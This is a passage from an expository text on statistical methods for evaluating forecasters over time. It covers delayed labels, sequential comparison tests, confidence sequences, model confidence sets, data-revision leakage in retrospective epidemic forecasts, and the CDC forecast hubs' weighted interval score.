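Prequential scoring uses a test-then-train loop, which, as Malialis and colleagues state, assumes that each label arrives before the next example. If labels take longer, the loop trains the model on labels it would not yet have in real use.

In the weather series, the rule "same as yesterday" is right 90% of the time. If weather reports arrived a week late, the last known day would be eight days before the forecast day, and copying it would be right only 58% of the time. An evaluation loop that ignores the delay would still score the rule at 90%.

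Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured the effect of late labels on CLOC with a network that received 128 photos per step. Its accuracy was 20.2% with no delay, 15.8% when labels came 10 steps late, and 11.7% when they came 100 steps late. About half of the drop came from the first 10 steps, or 1,280 photos, so even a short delay can matter. They also tried 12 existing methods that train on the newest photos before their labels arrive. On CLOC, none beat waiting for the labels, given the same amount of computation. Their own method, which retrains on old labelled photos that resemble the newest ones, did somewhat better, with 17.3% at 10 steps and 13.1% at 100.

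Delayed labels also prolong drops in accuracy. On the yearbook portraits, Botos and colleagues found that accuracy dipped briefly when men's appearance changed in the 1970s, then recovered as newer photos arrived. When labels arrived 10 or 50 steps late, the dip was deeper and lasted longer.

Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl designed their evaluation of student disengagement around this problem. The model makes a prediction at the end of each week in which a student was active, and the outcome is known seven days later. Courses start on different dates, so sorting the records by course week would put some outcomes from 2018 before predictions from 2014. Their procedure works as follows:

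1. Sort all predictions by the calendar time at which the model would issue them.
2. At each such time, train the model on every outcome that has become known since the last update.
3. Keep the model fixed while it makes all the predictions due at that time.
4. Hold those predictions back from training until their outcomes are known.

Step 3 matters because many predictions are due at the same time. Suppose 100 students on a course all go inactive in the week of a public holiday. A loop that trains after each student would learn from the first few outcomes to predict inactivity, and would then predict the rest correctly, even though no outcome was known when the predictions were due. The score would also depend on the arbitrary order of the students in the file.

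Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl used data up to April 2017 to choose the models, calibrate their probabilities, and set the alert thresholds, then scored predictions from the following two years. They did not run the careless loop for comparison, so the results don't show how much it would have inflated the scores.

Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria distinguish labels whose delay has nothing to do with the model or the outcome from labels whose arrival depends on either. A score on the labels that have arrived is only out of date in the first case, but it can be badly wrong in the second. Suppose a bank's model approves 700 of 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 35 default. Of the 300 it rejects, 120 would have defaulted and 180 would have repaid. The bank measures an error rate of 35/700, or 5%, but the 180 mistaken rejections are also errors, so the true rate is 215/1,000, or 21.5%. The bank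 could get an estimate that is correct on average by approving a random 30 of the 300 anyway and counting each of them ten times, but this would lead to about 12 extra defaults.

Prati and de Faria propose a less demanding correction for late or missing labels. Until a label arrives, they use the model's own probabilities in its place. If the model gives a transaction a 20% chance of being fraud, it counts as 0.2 of a fraud and 0.8 of a normal transaction. The bias in this estimate depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration tends to get worse when the data change, which is also when evaluators most need the correction. In their experiments, the correction recovered the share of positive cases caught in some real settings, but it only partly corrected other measures.

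Training time can cause a delay too. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) describes a test in which new data keep arriving while the model trains, so slow methods miss some of the training examples. In this test, simple experience replay beat all the more elaborate methods it was compared with.

### Hold-out, prequential and parallel k-fold scores

The choice of evaluation procedure can change a published result considerably. In *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022) compare three procedures for evaluating a model that learns from a stream. They also found that five papers reported accuracies between 66.8% and 80.3% for the same type of decision tree on the same forest data.

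In periodic hold-out evaluation, the evaluator scores the current model at intervals on a separate test set, replacing old test cases as the data change. This gives a clean estimate each time but misses changes between tests. Haug and colleagues recommend it only when both the data and the model are known to be stable. That seems too strict, because a fresh random sample, like the engineer's 1,000 messages from this week's mail, gives a sound estimate even if the data are changing. The main risks are reusing an old test set and testing too rarely to notice a short collapse in performance.

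Prequential evaluation tests on every item, so it's more likely to catch brief changes in the data. Its running average starts with the errors of an untrained model, so Haug and colleagues also suggest windows or fading factors. Gama and colleagues prove that if the examples are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and the learner approaches the lowest possible error, then the hold-out error and the running average converge to that error. Windowed and faded errors come close to it too. The choice between these scores therefore matters mainly early on, or when the data change.

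Parallel k-fold evaluation runs k copies of the model. In the cross-validation version, one randomly chosen copy is tested on each new item and all the others train on it. In another version, one copy trains on the item and the others are tested on it. A third version draws a random whole number for each copy. If the number is zero, the copy is tested on the item. Otherwise, it trains on the item that many times. Unlike in ordinary cross-validation, each copy is tested only on items that come after the ones it has trained on. The procedure takes roughly k times as much computation as running one model.

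The k scores show how much the result depends on which items each copy of the learner trained on, and Haug and colleagues recommend the procedure when an evaluator needs a test of statistical significance. But all the copies go through the same changes at the same time. If a stream contains one abrupt change, ten copies give ten measurements of how the learner handled that change, but little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

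## Deciding whether one forecaster is better than another

Two forecasters scored on the same sequence almost never have the same average loss, so one will look better even if they are equally good. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two sets of US inflation forecasts, one from a survey with a mean squared error of 1.80 and one from bond prices with a mean squared error of 1.92. The survey's lower error on this sample may only be due to luck.

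To judge this, an evaluator works with the loss differences. If A and B are the forecasters, the difference on item t is

d(t) = loss of B on item t − loss of A on item t

A positive difference means A did better on that item. The average difference, d̄, is the gap between the two average losses.

### Why the usual standard error fails

The usual standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the values divided by √n. Suppose the inflation comparison covers 100 quarters and the loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is then 0.05, so the gap of 0.12 is 2.4 standard errors from zero and looks significant at the 5% level.

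That calculation treats the differences as independent. But if the survey underestimates inflation for a whole year, it will probably do worse than the bond forecast four quarters in a row. Suppose the correlation between differences is 0.5 for neighbouring quarters and halves with each additional quarter between them. The variance of the average is then three times what it would be if the differences were independent, and the gap is only 1.4 standard errors from zero. With this much dependence, the usual test would find a significant difference between two equally good forecasters about 26% of the time.

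The formula also assumes that the expected difference is constant. If A is better in some years and B in others, the standard deviation reflects both chance and real changes in relative skill, and the gap can't be summarized by a single number.

### If the gap is stable: the Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano addressed the dependence in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). Their statistic divides the average difference by a standard error that includes the covariances:

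DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …) / n)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k items apart. The evaluator estimates these from the data, uses a limited number of terms, and usually gives the later ones less weight. If the two forecasters are equally accurate and the record is long, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test works with almost any loss, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how the forecasters made their forecasts.

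The Diebold-Mariano test estimates the expected loss difference, which it assumes is the same for every item. It also assumes that the covariance between the loss differences on two items depends only on how far apart the items are, not on when they occurred. Diebold concedes that no economic series meets these assumptions exactly, but thinks they are often close enough. Two forecasters tend to struggle at the same times, so any drift that their losses share cancels in the difference. An evaluator can check the assumptions by plotting the differences and testing them for trends and sudden breaks.

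When the expected difference does change, the test usually becomes too conservative. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that its false-alarm rate then tends to zero as the record grows, and that it can miss real differences. Suppose A's expected advantage is 0.3 in the first half of a long record and 0.1 in the second, with independent noise of variance 1. Differences from the same half then appear correlated, which adds about 0.01 to each estimated covariance between nearby items. If the evaluator includes 30 covariances at full weight, the estimated variance rises from 1 to about 1.6, which makes the standard error 27% too large.

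Diebold mainly objects to economists using the test to compare models. They fit two models to the early part of a record, forecast the rest, and test the differences. He argues that anyone who wants to know which model describes the data better should use the whole sample, for example by comparing marginal likelihoods. The marginal likelihood is itself a cumulative log loss that starts at the first item, so his objection applies to throwing away the early forecasts more than to sequential scoring. He still recommends the test for deciding which forecasts were more accurate.

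### If the gap depends on circumstances: the Giacomini–White test

Suppose A's expected loss is 0.2 lower than B's in quarters after a rise in oil prices and 0.2 higher in other quarters, and both kinds of quarter are equally common. The average difference is zero, so there is nothing for the Diebold–Mariano test to detect. But a forecaster who looks at oil prices can tell which forecast to use.

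Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, test for this. Their null hypothesis is

E[d(t + 1) | what the forecaster knows at time t] = 0, for every t

In words, nobody can predict today which forecast will be more accurate tomorrow. For one-step forecasts, the evaluator picks a quantity h(t) that is available before the outcome and multiplies it by the next loss difference to get Z(t + 1) = h(t) × d(t + 1). Under the null hypothesis these products average zero. With a single h, the statistic is

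n × (average of Z)² / (average of Z²)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the oil example, let h be 1 after a rise and −1 otherwise, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 quarters the statistic would be around 100 × 0.04 / 0.29, or 13.8. The evaluator can then choose A after a rise in oil prices and B after a fall.

Giacomini and White's hypothesis concerns the forecasts as issued, with parameters estimated from limited data. This matters when a large model contains a small one that is already correct. With the true parameters, both models would forecast identically, but in practice the large one has more parameters to estimate and forecasts worse. Giacomini and White therefore treat the estimation method and the length of the training window as part of what they are comparing.

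Their test allows the distribution of the data to change over time, but it requires that the influence of the past fades quickly and that each forecast uses a training window of limited length. It therefore doesn't cover a model that trains on all earlier data. They applied the test to eight US economic series. For the four price indexes, they could not distinguish three elaborate methods from a simple autoregression, while a Bayesian method did best on the four measures of real activity.

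### Checking more than once

Both tests are valid when the evaluator fixes the length of the record in advance and tests once. An evaluator who retests after each item and stops at the first significant result will declare a winner too often. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, simulated an "optimist" and a "pessimist" whose forecasts were always equally far from the true probability. When the tests were run after every item, the chance of having falsely declared a winner passed 5% after roughly 100 items for the Diebold–Mariano test and 1,000 for the Giacomini–White test. It was still rising at 10,000 items.

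Ville's inequality, which also justifies the alarms of exchangeability martingales, removes the problem. Take any quantity M(t) that starts at 1, never falls below 0, and whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Then

P(M(t) ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

If one of two forecasters is right, the ratio of the probability the other gives to the data to the probability the right one gives stays the same on average with each new observation. Suppose the next observation is 1 with probability p, as Laplace's rule predicts, and a rival gives it probability q. The ratio of the rival's probability to Laplace's is multiplied by q/p after a 1 and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) after a 0. The expected multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals 1.

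Here is the ratio on the sequence 11110000 when the rival is the forecaster that expects a repeat with probability 0.8.

| Item | Outcome | Repeat forecaster | Laplace's rule | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2/3 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 3/4 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4/5 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1/6 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.8 | 2/7 | 4.30 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.8 | 3/8 | 9.18 |
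| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 4/9 | 16.5 |

Rejecting Laplace's forecasts at the 5% level requires a ratio of 20, so 16.5 after eight outcomes isn't enough. Even a repeat probability of 6/7, the best choice in hindsight, would give only 17.8. But the evaluator may continue to the next outcome without correcting for having already checked the ratio. If the ninth outcome is a 0, the ratio rises to 26.4, which is enough to reject, and if it is a 1, the ratio drops to 6.6.

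Rejection would mean that Laplace's forecasts are not the true probabilities, but not that the repeat forecaster's are. Real forecasters are nearly always wrong to some degree, so it is more useful to ask which of the two has been less wrong on average.

### Confidence sequences for the average difference

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each item, that all contain their targets at once with a stated probability, such as 95%. An ordinary 95% interval promises this only for a single time fixed in advance. Choe and Ramdas construct confidence sequences for

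Δ(t) = (1/t) × the sum, over items 1 to t, of E[d(i) | everything that happened before outcome i]

Δ(t) is A's average advantage over B so far, after removing the luck in each outcome. Suppose the true chance of rain one day is 0.8, and A forecasts 0.7 and B forecasts 0.5. Under the Brier score, A's expected advantage that day is 0.3² − 0.1², or 0.08, whether or not it rains. We can't observe the true chances, so we can't calculate Δ(t), but the average of the observed score differences is an unbiased estimate of it.

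The method assumes almost nothing about the data. The true chance may jump, drift or even respond to the forecasts, and the forecasters may use any information available before the outcome. The loss differences only have to be bounded, as they are for the Brier score, where they lie between −1 and 1. The simplest version of the interval is then

d̄ ± √((t + ρ) × ln((t + ρ) / (α²ρ))) / t

The evaluator chooses the positive number ρ in advance, and this choice determines the sample sizes at which the interval is tightest. The table compares the interval's margin, for ρ = 100 and 95% confidence, with Hoeffding's margin for a single look.

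| Items | One look | Any number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.27 | ±0.37 |
| 1,000 | ±0.086 | ±0.096 |
| 10,000 | ±0.027 | ±0.033 |

At 1,000 items, being able to check the results at any time widens the interval by only 12%. Choe and Ramdas recommend a tighter version that replaces t in the square root with a running measure of how much the differences have varied, and uses a slightly different boundary.

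The same theory gives a measure of evidence that behaves like the probability ratio. For loss differences between −1 and 1 it is

E(t) = exp(λ × (d(1) + … + d(t)) − ψ(λ) × V(t))

where V(t) adds up the squared gaps between each difference and the average of the earlier ones, and ψ(λ) = (−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ)/4. The evaluator fixes λ between 0 and 1/2 or averages over several values. If A has never been ahead on average, the chance that E(t) ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

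On 11110000, the repeat forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.15 lower than that of Laplace's rule. Even with ρ = 1, which suits very short records, the interval for this difference is 0.15 ± 1.07, wider than the range of possible differences. The most favourable λ gives E(8) = 1.6, whereas the probability ratio is 16.5. The ratio grows faster because it tests a much narrower hypothesis, that one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right.

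Comparisons on real data need long records too. Choe and Ramdas compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities they converted from Las Vegas betting odds, using all 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. At the end, the 95% interval for the odds' advantage in average Brier score was 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the evidence measure was 2,979. The interval clearly favoured the odds only after about 10,000 games. This advantage is tiny, but the odds beat even a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.007 to 0.011.

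Alexander Henzi and Johanna Ziegel published an earlier sequential test in 2022. Its null hypothesis is that A is no better than B on any item, so rejecting it shows only that A was better on at least one item. A forecaster who is slightly better every Sunday and much worse on the other six days would eventually pass this test. In rain forecasts for Frankfurt airport, there was strong evidence that one way of correcting a weather model's output beat another at some time between 2012 and 2017, but not that it was better on average.

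The table sets out what each method is about.

| Method | Quantity | Main assumption | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold–Mariano | One constant expected difference | Stable mean and covariances | No |
| Giacomini–White | Expected next difference, given current information | Influence of the past fades; limited training window | No |
| Probability ratio | Whether one forecaster's probabilities are true | Rival's forecasts use only the past | Yes |
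| Confidence sequence | Average expected difference so far | Bounded differences | Yes |

Confidence sequences are hard to use with log loss because it is unbounded. The evaluator has to either cap it, which makes it improper, or rescale it in a way that works for yes-or-no outcomes. Forecasts made several steps ahead are even harder to compare. Choe and Ramdas offer valid but weak tests for them, and leave a confidence sequence for the average difference in scores as an open problem.

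### Choosing among many models

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and an evaluator tests each pair at the 5% level, 2.25 pairs will show a false winner on average. To address this, Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed the model confidence set in 2011. The procedure tests whether the remaining models are equally good, drops the worst if the test rejects equality, and repeats until it no longer does. The surviving set contains the best models with a probability the evaluator chooses, but this guarantee assumes that the evaluator runs the procedure only once, on a long record whose loss differences are stable.

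Sebastian Arnold and colleagues have since built a version for continuous monitoring. According to Li and Zhu's *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026), the procedure computes an evidence measure like E(t) for every ordered pair of M models. It drops a model while the evidence favoring any other model over it is at least M(M − 1)/δ, where δ is the allowed error probability. A dropped model can return if the evidence against it shrinks. For ten models and δ = 5%, the threshold is 1,800 instead of 20, which takes 2.5 times as long to reach if evidence grows by a constant factor per item.

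#### A set for the next period

Li and Zheng (2025), in *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series*, aim at the next period. Their Model Prediction Set lists the candidates that may have the lowest loss next time, and should miss the actual winner in no more than, say, 20% of periods over the long run. In each period, it works as follows:

1. It builds model confidence sets from all past losses, at a range of confidence levels.
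2. It picks a level by weighing the size of the set against a penalty for missing the winner, using how the levels did in recent periods.
3. Once the outcome arrives, it raises the penalty by 320 if the set missed the winner and lowers it by 80 if not.
4. Whenever the penalty reaches 2,000, it lists every model.

One miss cancels four hits, which keeps the miss rate near 20%. With these recommended settings, the miss rate after T periods is within 6/T of the target for any data, so it is within 0.4 percentage points after 1,500 periods.

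Tests of the new method used simulated losses, 726 days of oil temperatures from an electrical transformer, and 1,304 days of the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility. Each test had ten candidate models, and the miss rate stayed close to 20%. The ordinary model confidence set kept all ten models throughout the VIX test. The new method often produced sets with a single model. For the VIX, the favoured model was first one type of neural network, then briefly a simple autoregression, and then a Transformer. Each update took 25.6 seconds on a server with 128 processor cores, mostly because building the confidence sets requires repeated resampling.

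The guarantee is easy to satisfy, though. A method that listed all ten models in four periods out of five and none in the fifth would also miss 20% of winners. In one of the simulations, all ten candidates drew their losses independently from the same distribution, so nothing could predict the next winner. A set with one model contains the winner 10% of the time, and the sets have to average eight models to contain it 80% of the time. The 20% miss rate is an average over all the sets, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the small ones, which are the ones a user would act on.

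#### A set that respects an error limit

Li and Zhu's method, from September 2026, compares procedures that issue prediction intervals. A procedure's intervals should miss the outcome no more than, say, 5% of the time, and the best procedure is the one with the narrowest intervals among those that meet this limit. A single score that combines width and misses can favour a procedure whose intervals are narrow but miss too often.

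One method computes a confidence sequence for each procedure's average miss probability so far, minus the allowed rate. It drops a procedure if the whole interval is above zero, because the procedure misses too often. It also drops a procedure if a narrower one has an interval entirely at or below zero, and so meets the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining set contains the narrowest acceptable procedure at every time, even if the sequence is non-stationary.

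They ran six procedures on 3,000 simulated observations, 1,000 times per setting, with δ = 10%. The set kept the right procedure from start to finish in every run with constant conditions or an abrupt change, and in 99.9% of runs with gradual drift. This is well above the guaranteed 90%, so the sets are larger than they need to be. Under constant conditions, the average margin was still 3.6 percentage points after 750 observations and 1.9 after 2,250, which is wide for a limit of 5%.

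In that setting the right procedure missed exactly 5% of the time, and the method certified it as acceptable in only 0.1% of runs, so a wider procedure tended to stay in the set with it. Li and Zhu prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this. By their bound, confirming with 90% probability that a procedure meets a 5% limit takes at least 1,560 observations if its true miss rate is 4%, and about 6,500 if it is 4.5%. They suggest setting a slightly looser limit in advance.

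### The leader so far

Suppose A's expected loss is 0.1 lower than B's for 10,000 items, and then B's is 0.1 lower than A's for the next 5,000. A's average advantage over all 15,000 items is 0.033, and the simple confidence sequence with ρ = 100 has a margin of 0.027, so the evaluator would typically conclude that A is better on average. That conclusion is correct, but it isn't a reason to use A on future items.

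Comparing the forecasters on a subset of items can help if a rule fixed in advance picks the subset using only information available before each outcome. Choe and Ramdas show that their intervals remain valid for such a subset, such as all items from the current year. In the example, restarting the comparison at item 10,001 would reveal B's lead within about 1,000 items. The intervals are no longer guaranteed to be valid if the evaluator chooses the restart point after seeing the losses.

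Choe and Ramdas claim that their method can show that one forecaster *has done* better, but not that it *will do* better. Either forecaster could change, and so could the process they are forecasting. The conclusion applies to future items only if the evaluator adds an assumption, such as that the expected difference between the forecasters will stay constant. Giacomini and White's rule for choosing the next forecast also needs an assumption, that the link between oil prices and the better forecast will persist. Li and Zheng's sets adjust after a miss, but if conditions change they can miss several winners in a row before the penalty has adjusted enough.

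## Scoring forecasts made before the outcome exists

Prospective evaluation means recording forecasts before their outcomes exist and scoring them when the outcomes arrive. A rolling-origin or prequential test on old data imitates this, but it can fail to do so even if the code never trains on a later row, because the data may contain information that nobody had when the forecast would have been made.

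### Why replaying the past flatters a predictor

Official statistics often change after their first publication. A hospital that reports late or reclassifies a patient changes the count for a week that has already passed. A file downloaded at the end of a season therefore contains numbers that forecasters did not have during the season.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) tests a system called ERA on a replay of the 2024–25 season of US COVID-19 hospital admissions. ERA uses a language model to write forecasting programs and improve them step by step. For each forecasting period, it chose a program using the preceding six weeks, so the test kept the time order. ERA's average error was 11% lower than that of the combined forecast published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

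Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced this advantage to revised data. The CDC forecasts used the counts as they stood each week, while ERA used the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk sorted the 1,430 combinations of state and week by how much the most recent count available at the time was later revised. In the table, a ratio below 1 means ERA did better.

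| Later change in the latest count | Share of cases | ERA's error ÷ CDC's error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The two performed equally well where the count hardly changed. The nine cases with the largest revisions accounted for 20% of ERA's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that revisions explain virtually all of that advantage. Rerunning ERA on the original counts would have tested this more directly, but a better method should have had at least some advantage in the weeks without revisions, and ERA had none.

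Archived snapshots of the data, where they exist, can fix this problem, but they don't remove the designer's hindsight. CDC combines the flu forecasts of about 30 teams by taking their median, with equal weights. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) replayed three seasons to test whether giving more weight to teams with good recent scores would help. The table shows the error of three weighting methods for national hospital admissions, divided by the error of the plain median.

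| Method | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, last 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, last 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, last 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

Anyone who replayed only the 2024–25 season could have picked the weighted mean and reported a 20% improvement, but in 2022–23 its error was more than twice the plain median's. The 6-week median won in the first two seasons and lost in the next. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median until one method wins more consistently.

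Hindsight can also inflate a model's score on past data when nobody has compared scores. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, the 2024–25 flu season had two peaks several weeks apart, unlike the two seasons before it. A modeller who remembers that season is likely to build a model that can produce two peaks, and will then score well on a replay of it.

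### How an epidemic forecast hub works

CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect forecasts from many teams. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, describe how the hub handled forecasts of weekly deaths:

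1. Each team named one of its models, in advance, as the one to score.
2. Every week, before a deadline, the team uploaded forecasts to a public archive. They covered each state and at least the next four weeks.
3. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, at levels from 0.01 to 0.99. The quantile at level 0.9 is the number that the team thinks deaths have a 90% chance of not exceeding.
4. The hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble and published it.
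5. When the deaths were known, the evaluators scored every forecast against a source that the hub had named beforehand, the counts from Johns Hopkins University.

The hub also entered a "no change" baseline. Its median forecast for every future week was the latest week's count, and its uncertainty came from the size of past week-to-week changes.

The system still relied a little on trust. Teams sent or updated 230 of the 3,555 submissions more than 24 hours after the deadline. For these, they attested that they were only correcting errors in their code and had used no newer data.

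### The weighted interval score

Log loss needs a probability for every possible outcome, which 23 quantiles don't provide. The hub therefore used the weighted interval score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains in detail.

Pairs of quantiles form intervals. The quantiles at levels 0.25 and 0.75, for example, are the ends of the 50% interval. If an interval should miss the outcome with probability α, its score is

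interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

A miss costs 4 points per death for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval, because a forecaster who claims 90% confidence should rarely miss. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K intervals with the median m. If y is the outcome,

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × interval score over all K intervals) / (K + ½)

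Suppose a team forecasts a median of 50 deaths, a 50% interval of 40 to 60, and a 90% interval of 20 to 100, and 70 people die. The median is off by 20. The 50% interval is 20 wide and misses by 10, so it scores 20 + 4 × 10, or 60. The 90% interval contains the outcome and scores its width, 80. The weighted interval score (WIS) is (½ × 20 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 80) / 2.5, or 11.6.

The table compares this forecast with a narrower one and with a team that gives the single number 50 for every quantile.

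| 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if 52 die | WIS if 70 die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 20 to 100 | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| 45 to 55 | 40 to 65 | 1.9 | 13.5 |
| Only 50 | Only 50 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

The weighted interval score (WIS), like log loss, is a proper scoring rule. A narrow forecast scores better than a wide one if it's nearly right and worse if it isn't. For a single-number forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error, so the score is in deaths, and lower is better. The hub's version uses 11 intervals.

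The weighted interval score (WIS) can disagree with log loss when every forecast is badly wrong. Bracher and colleagues compare forecast F, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, with forecast G, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. F has the better log loss because its wider spread makes 190 slightly less improbable. G has the better WIS because its quantiles are closer to 190. Its score is 88.9, compared with 105.3 for F, where lower is better (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). If the outcome is the number of hospital beds needed, G is probably the more useful forecast, because a planner who prepared for its 95% quantile would have had 128 beds, compared with 118 for F.

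### The COVID-19 hub's record

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models, including a baseline and an ensemble, on forecasts of COVID-19 deaths one to four weeks ahead from April 2020 to October 2021. They divided each model's weighted interval score (WIS) by the baseline's, after adjusting for differences in which forecasts each team had submitted. The baseline predicted that weekly deaths would stay at the previous week's level. Eighteen models, including the ensemble, beat it with ratios below 1. Nine did no better than the baseline, and the worst had a ratio above 3.

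Most models were also overconfident. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, but three models' intervals did so only about a third of the time. The IHME model's early forecasts had also missed far too often. It now beat the baseline, with a relative score of 0.79, but its 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes.

Errors grew with the horizon, and across teams they were about 76% higher four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their errors were 2.9 to 4 times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. The baseline's error grew faster than most models' errors did. Eleven models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. Last week's count is hard to beat as a forecast of next week's, so a model has more chance to show skill at longer horizons.

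The ensemble had the lowest relative score, 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. For most of the period it took the median of all the models' forecasts at each quantile level. It was the only model that beat the baseline in every state and territory. It ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts, but it ranked first less often than any other model. This is expected of a median, since some model is usually closer to the outcome, but a different one each time. The best individual models were nearly as good, at 0.63 and 0.64, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which ones they would be.

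The ensemble did worst when the trend changed, predicting too few deaths as they rose and too many as they fell. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. Its average error four weeks ahead was highest in early December 2020, when 15 of the 26 other models did better.

Ranking models on turning points alone can reward the wrong model. A model that forecasts a doubling of deaths every week would look excellent if scored only on the weeks before a doubling. Cramer and colleagues point out that it's hard to adapt proper scoring rules to value turning points without encouraging such false alarms. It is safer to score all the weeks and then show the scores for turning points separately.

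Deaths may also have been easy to forecast, because they follow reported cases by some weeks. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that public communication of the hub's case forecasts paused at one point.

### Recent flu seasons and the first AI winner

CDC has run a similar contest for influenza, called FluSight, since 2013. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, the first season with hospital admissions as the target, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The ensemble ranked second in the first of these seasons and fifth in the next.

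Frutos and colleagues give scores for the three seasons after that first one. The table shows the average WIS for forecasts of hospital admissions by state and territory.

| Season | Baseline | Ensemble | Ensemble's reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 85 | 62 | 27% |
| 2023–24 | 57 | 43 | 25% |
| 2024–25 | 125 | 75 | 40% |

The 2024–25 season was much harder to forecast. Admissions peaked at more than 50,000 a week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in each of the previous two seasons. The ensemble's error rose, but the baseline's more than doubled.

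In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) found no type of model that was consistently best across ten seasons. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every season. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, though the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. Teams may improve with practice, but weak teams may also drop out.

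Machine learning models have climbed the influenza forecasting rankings. One of them, Influpaint, fills in the remaining weeks of a flu season with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that Influpaint placed 9th of 17 in 2022–23 and was among the leaders by 2024–25.

In 2025–26 Google entered a revised version of ERA that combines several machine-written models instead of selecting one, and this time it had to submit its forecasts before the outcomes existed. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that it matched or beat CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leaderboards for all three. CDC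 published its own *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) on 30 September, and Shamsi (2026) writes in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that CDC found Google's model the best at forecasting flu admissions.

This result is much stronger evidence than the replay of 2024–25, because no revised count could have reached the system before it made its forecasts. It doesn't confirm the earlier claim, since the method had changed in between. It also comes from a single season, and Bracher and Funk warn that relative performance can vary greatly from one period to another.

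### Language models that may know the answer

A language model learns from text collected up to a training cut-off date. If asked in 2026 to "forecast" the 2024 US election, it may remember the result. Researchers therefore test models on events that have happened since the cut-off, so they can score a new model at once instead of waiting for outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) examines how such tests go wrong.

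Stated cut-offs are unreliable because developers publish them to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes out of date, not to separate training data from test data. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of events in November. When Paleka and colleagues changed the cut-off to November in the prompt, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede that the answer might have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, since its weights can't contain information from after that date.

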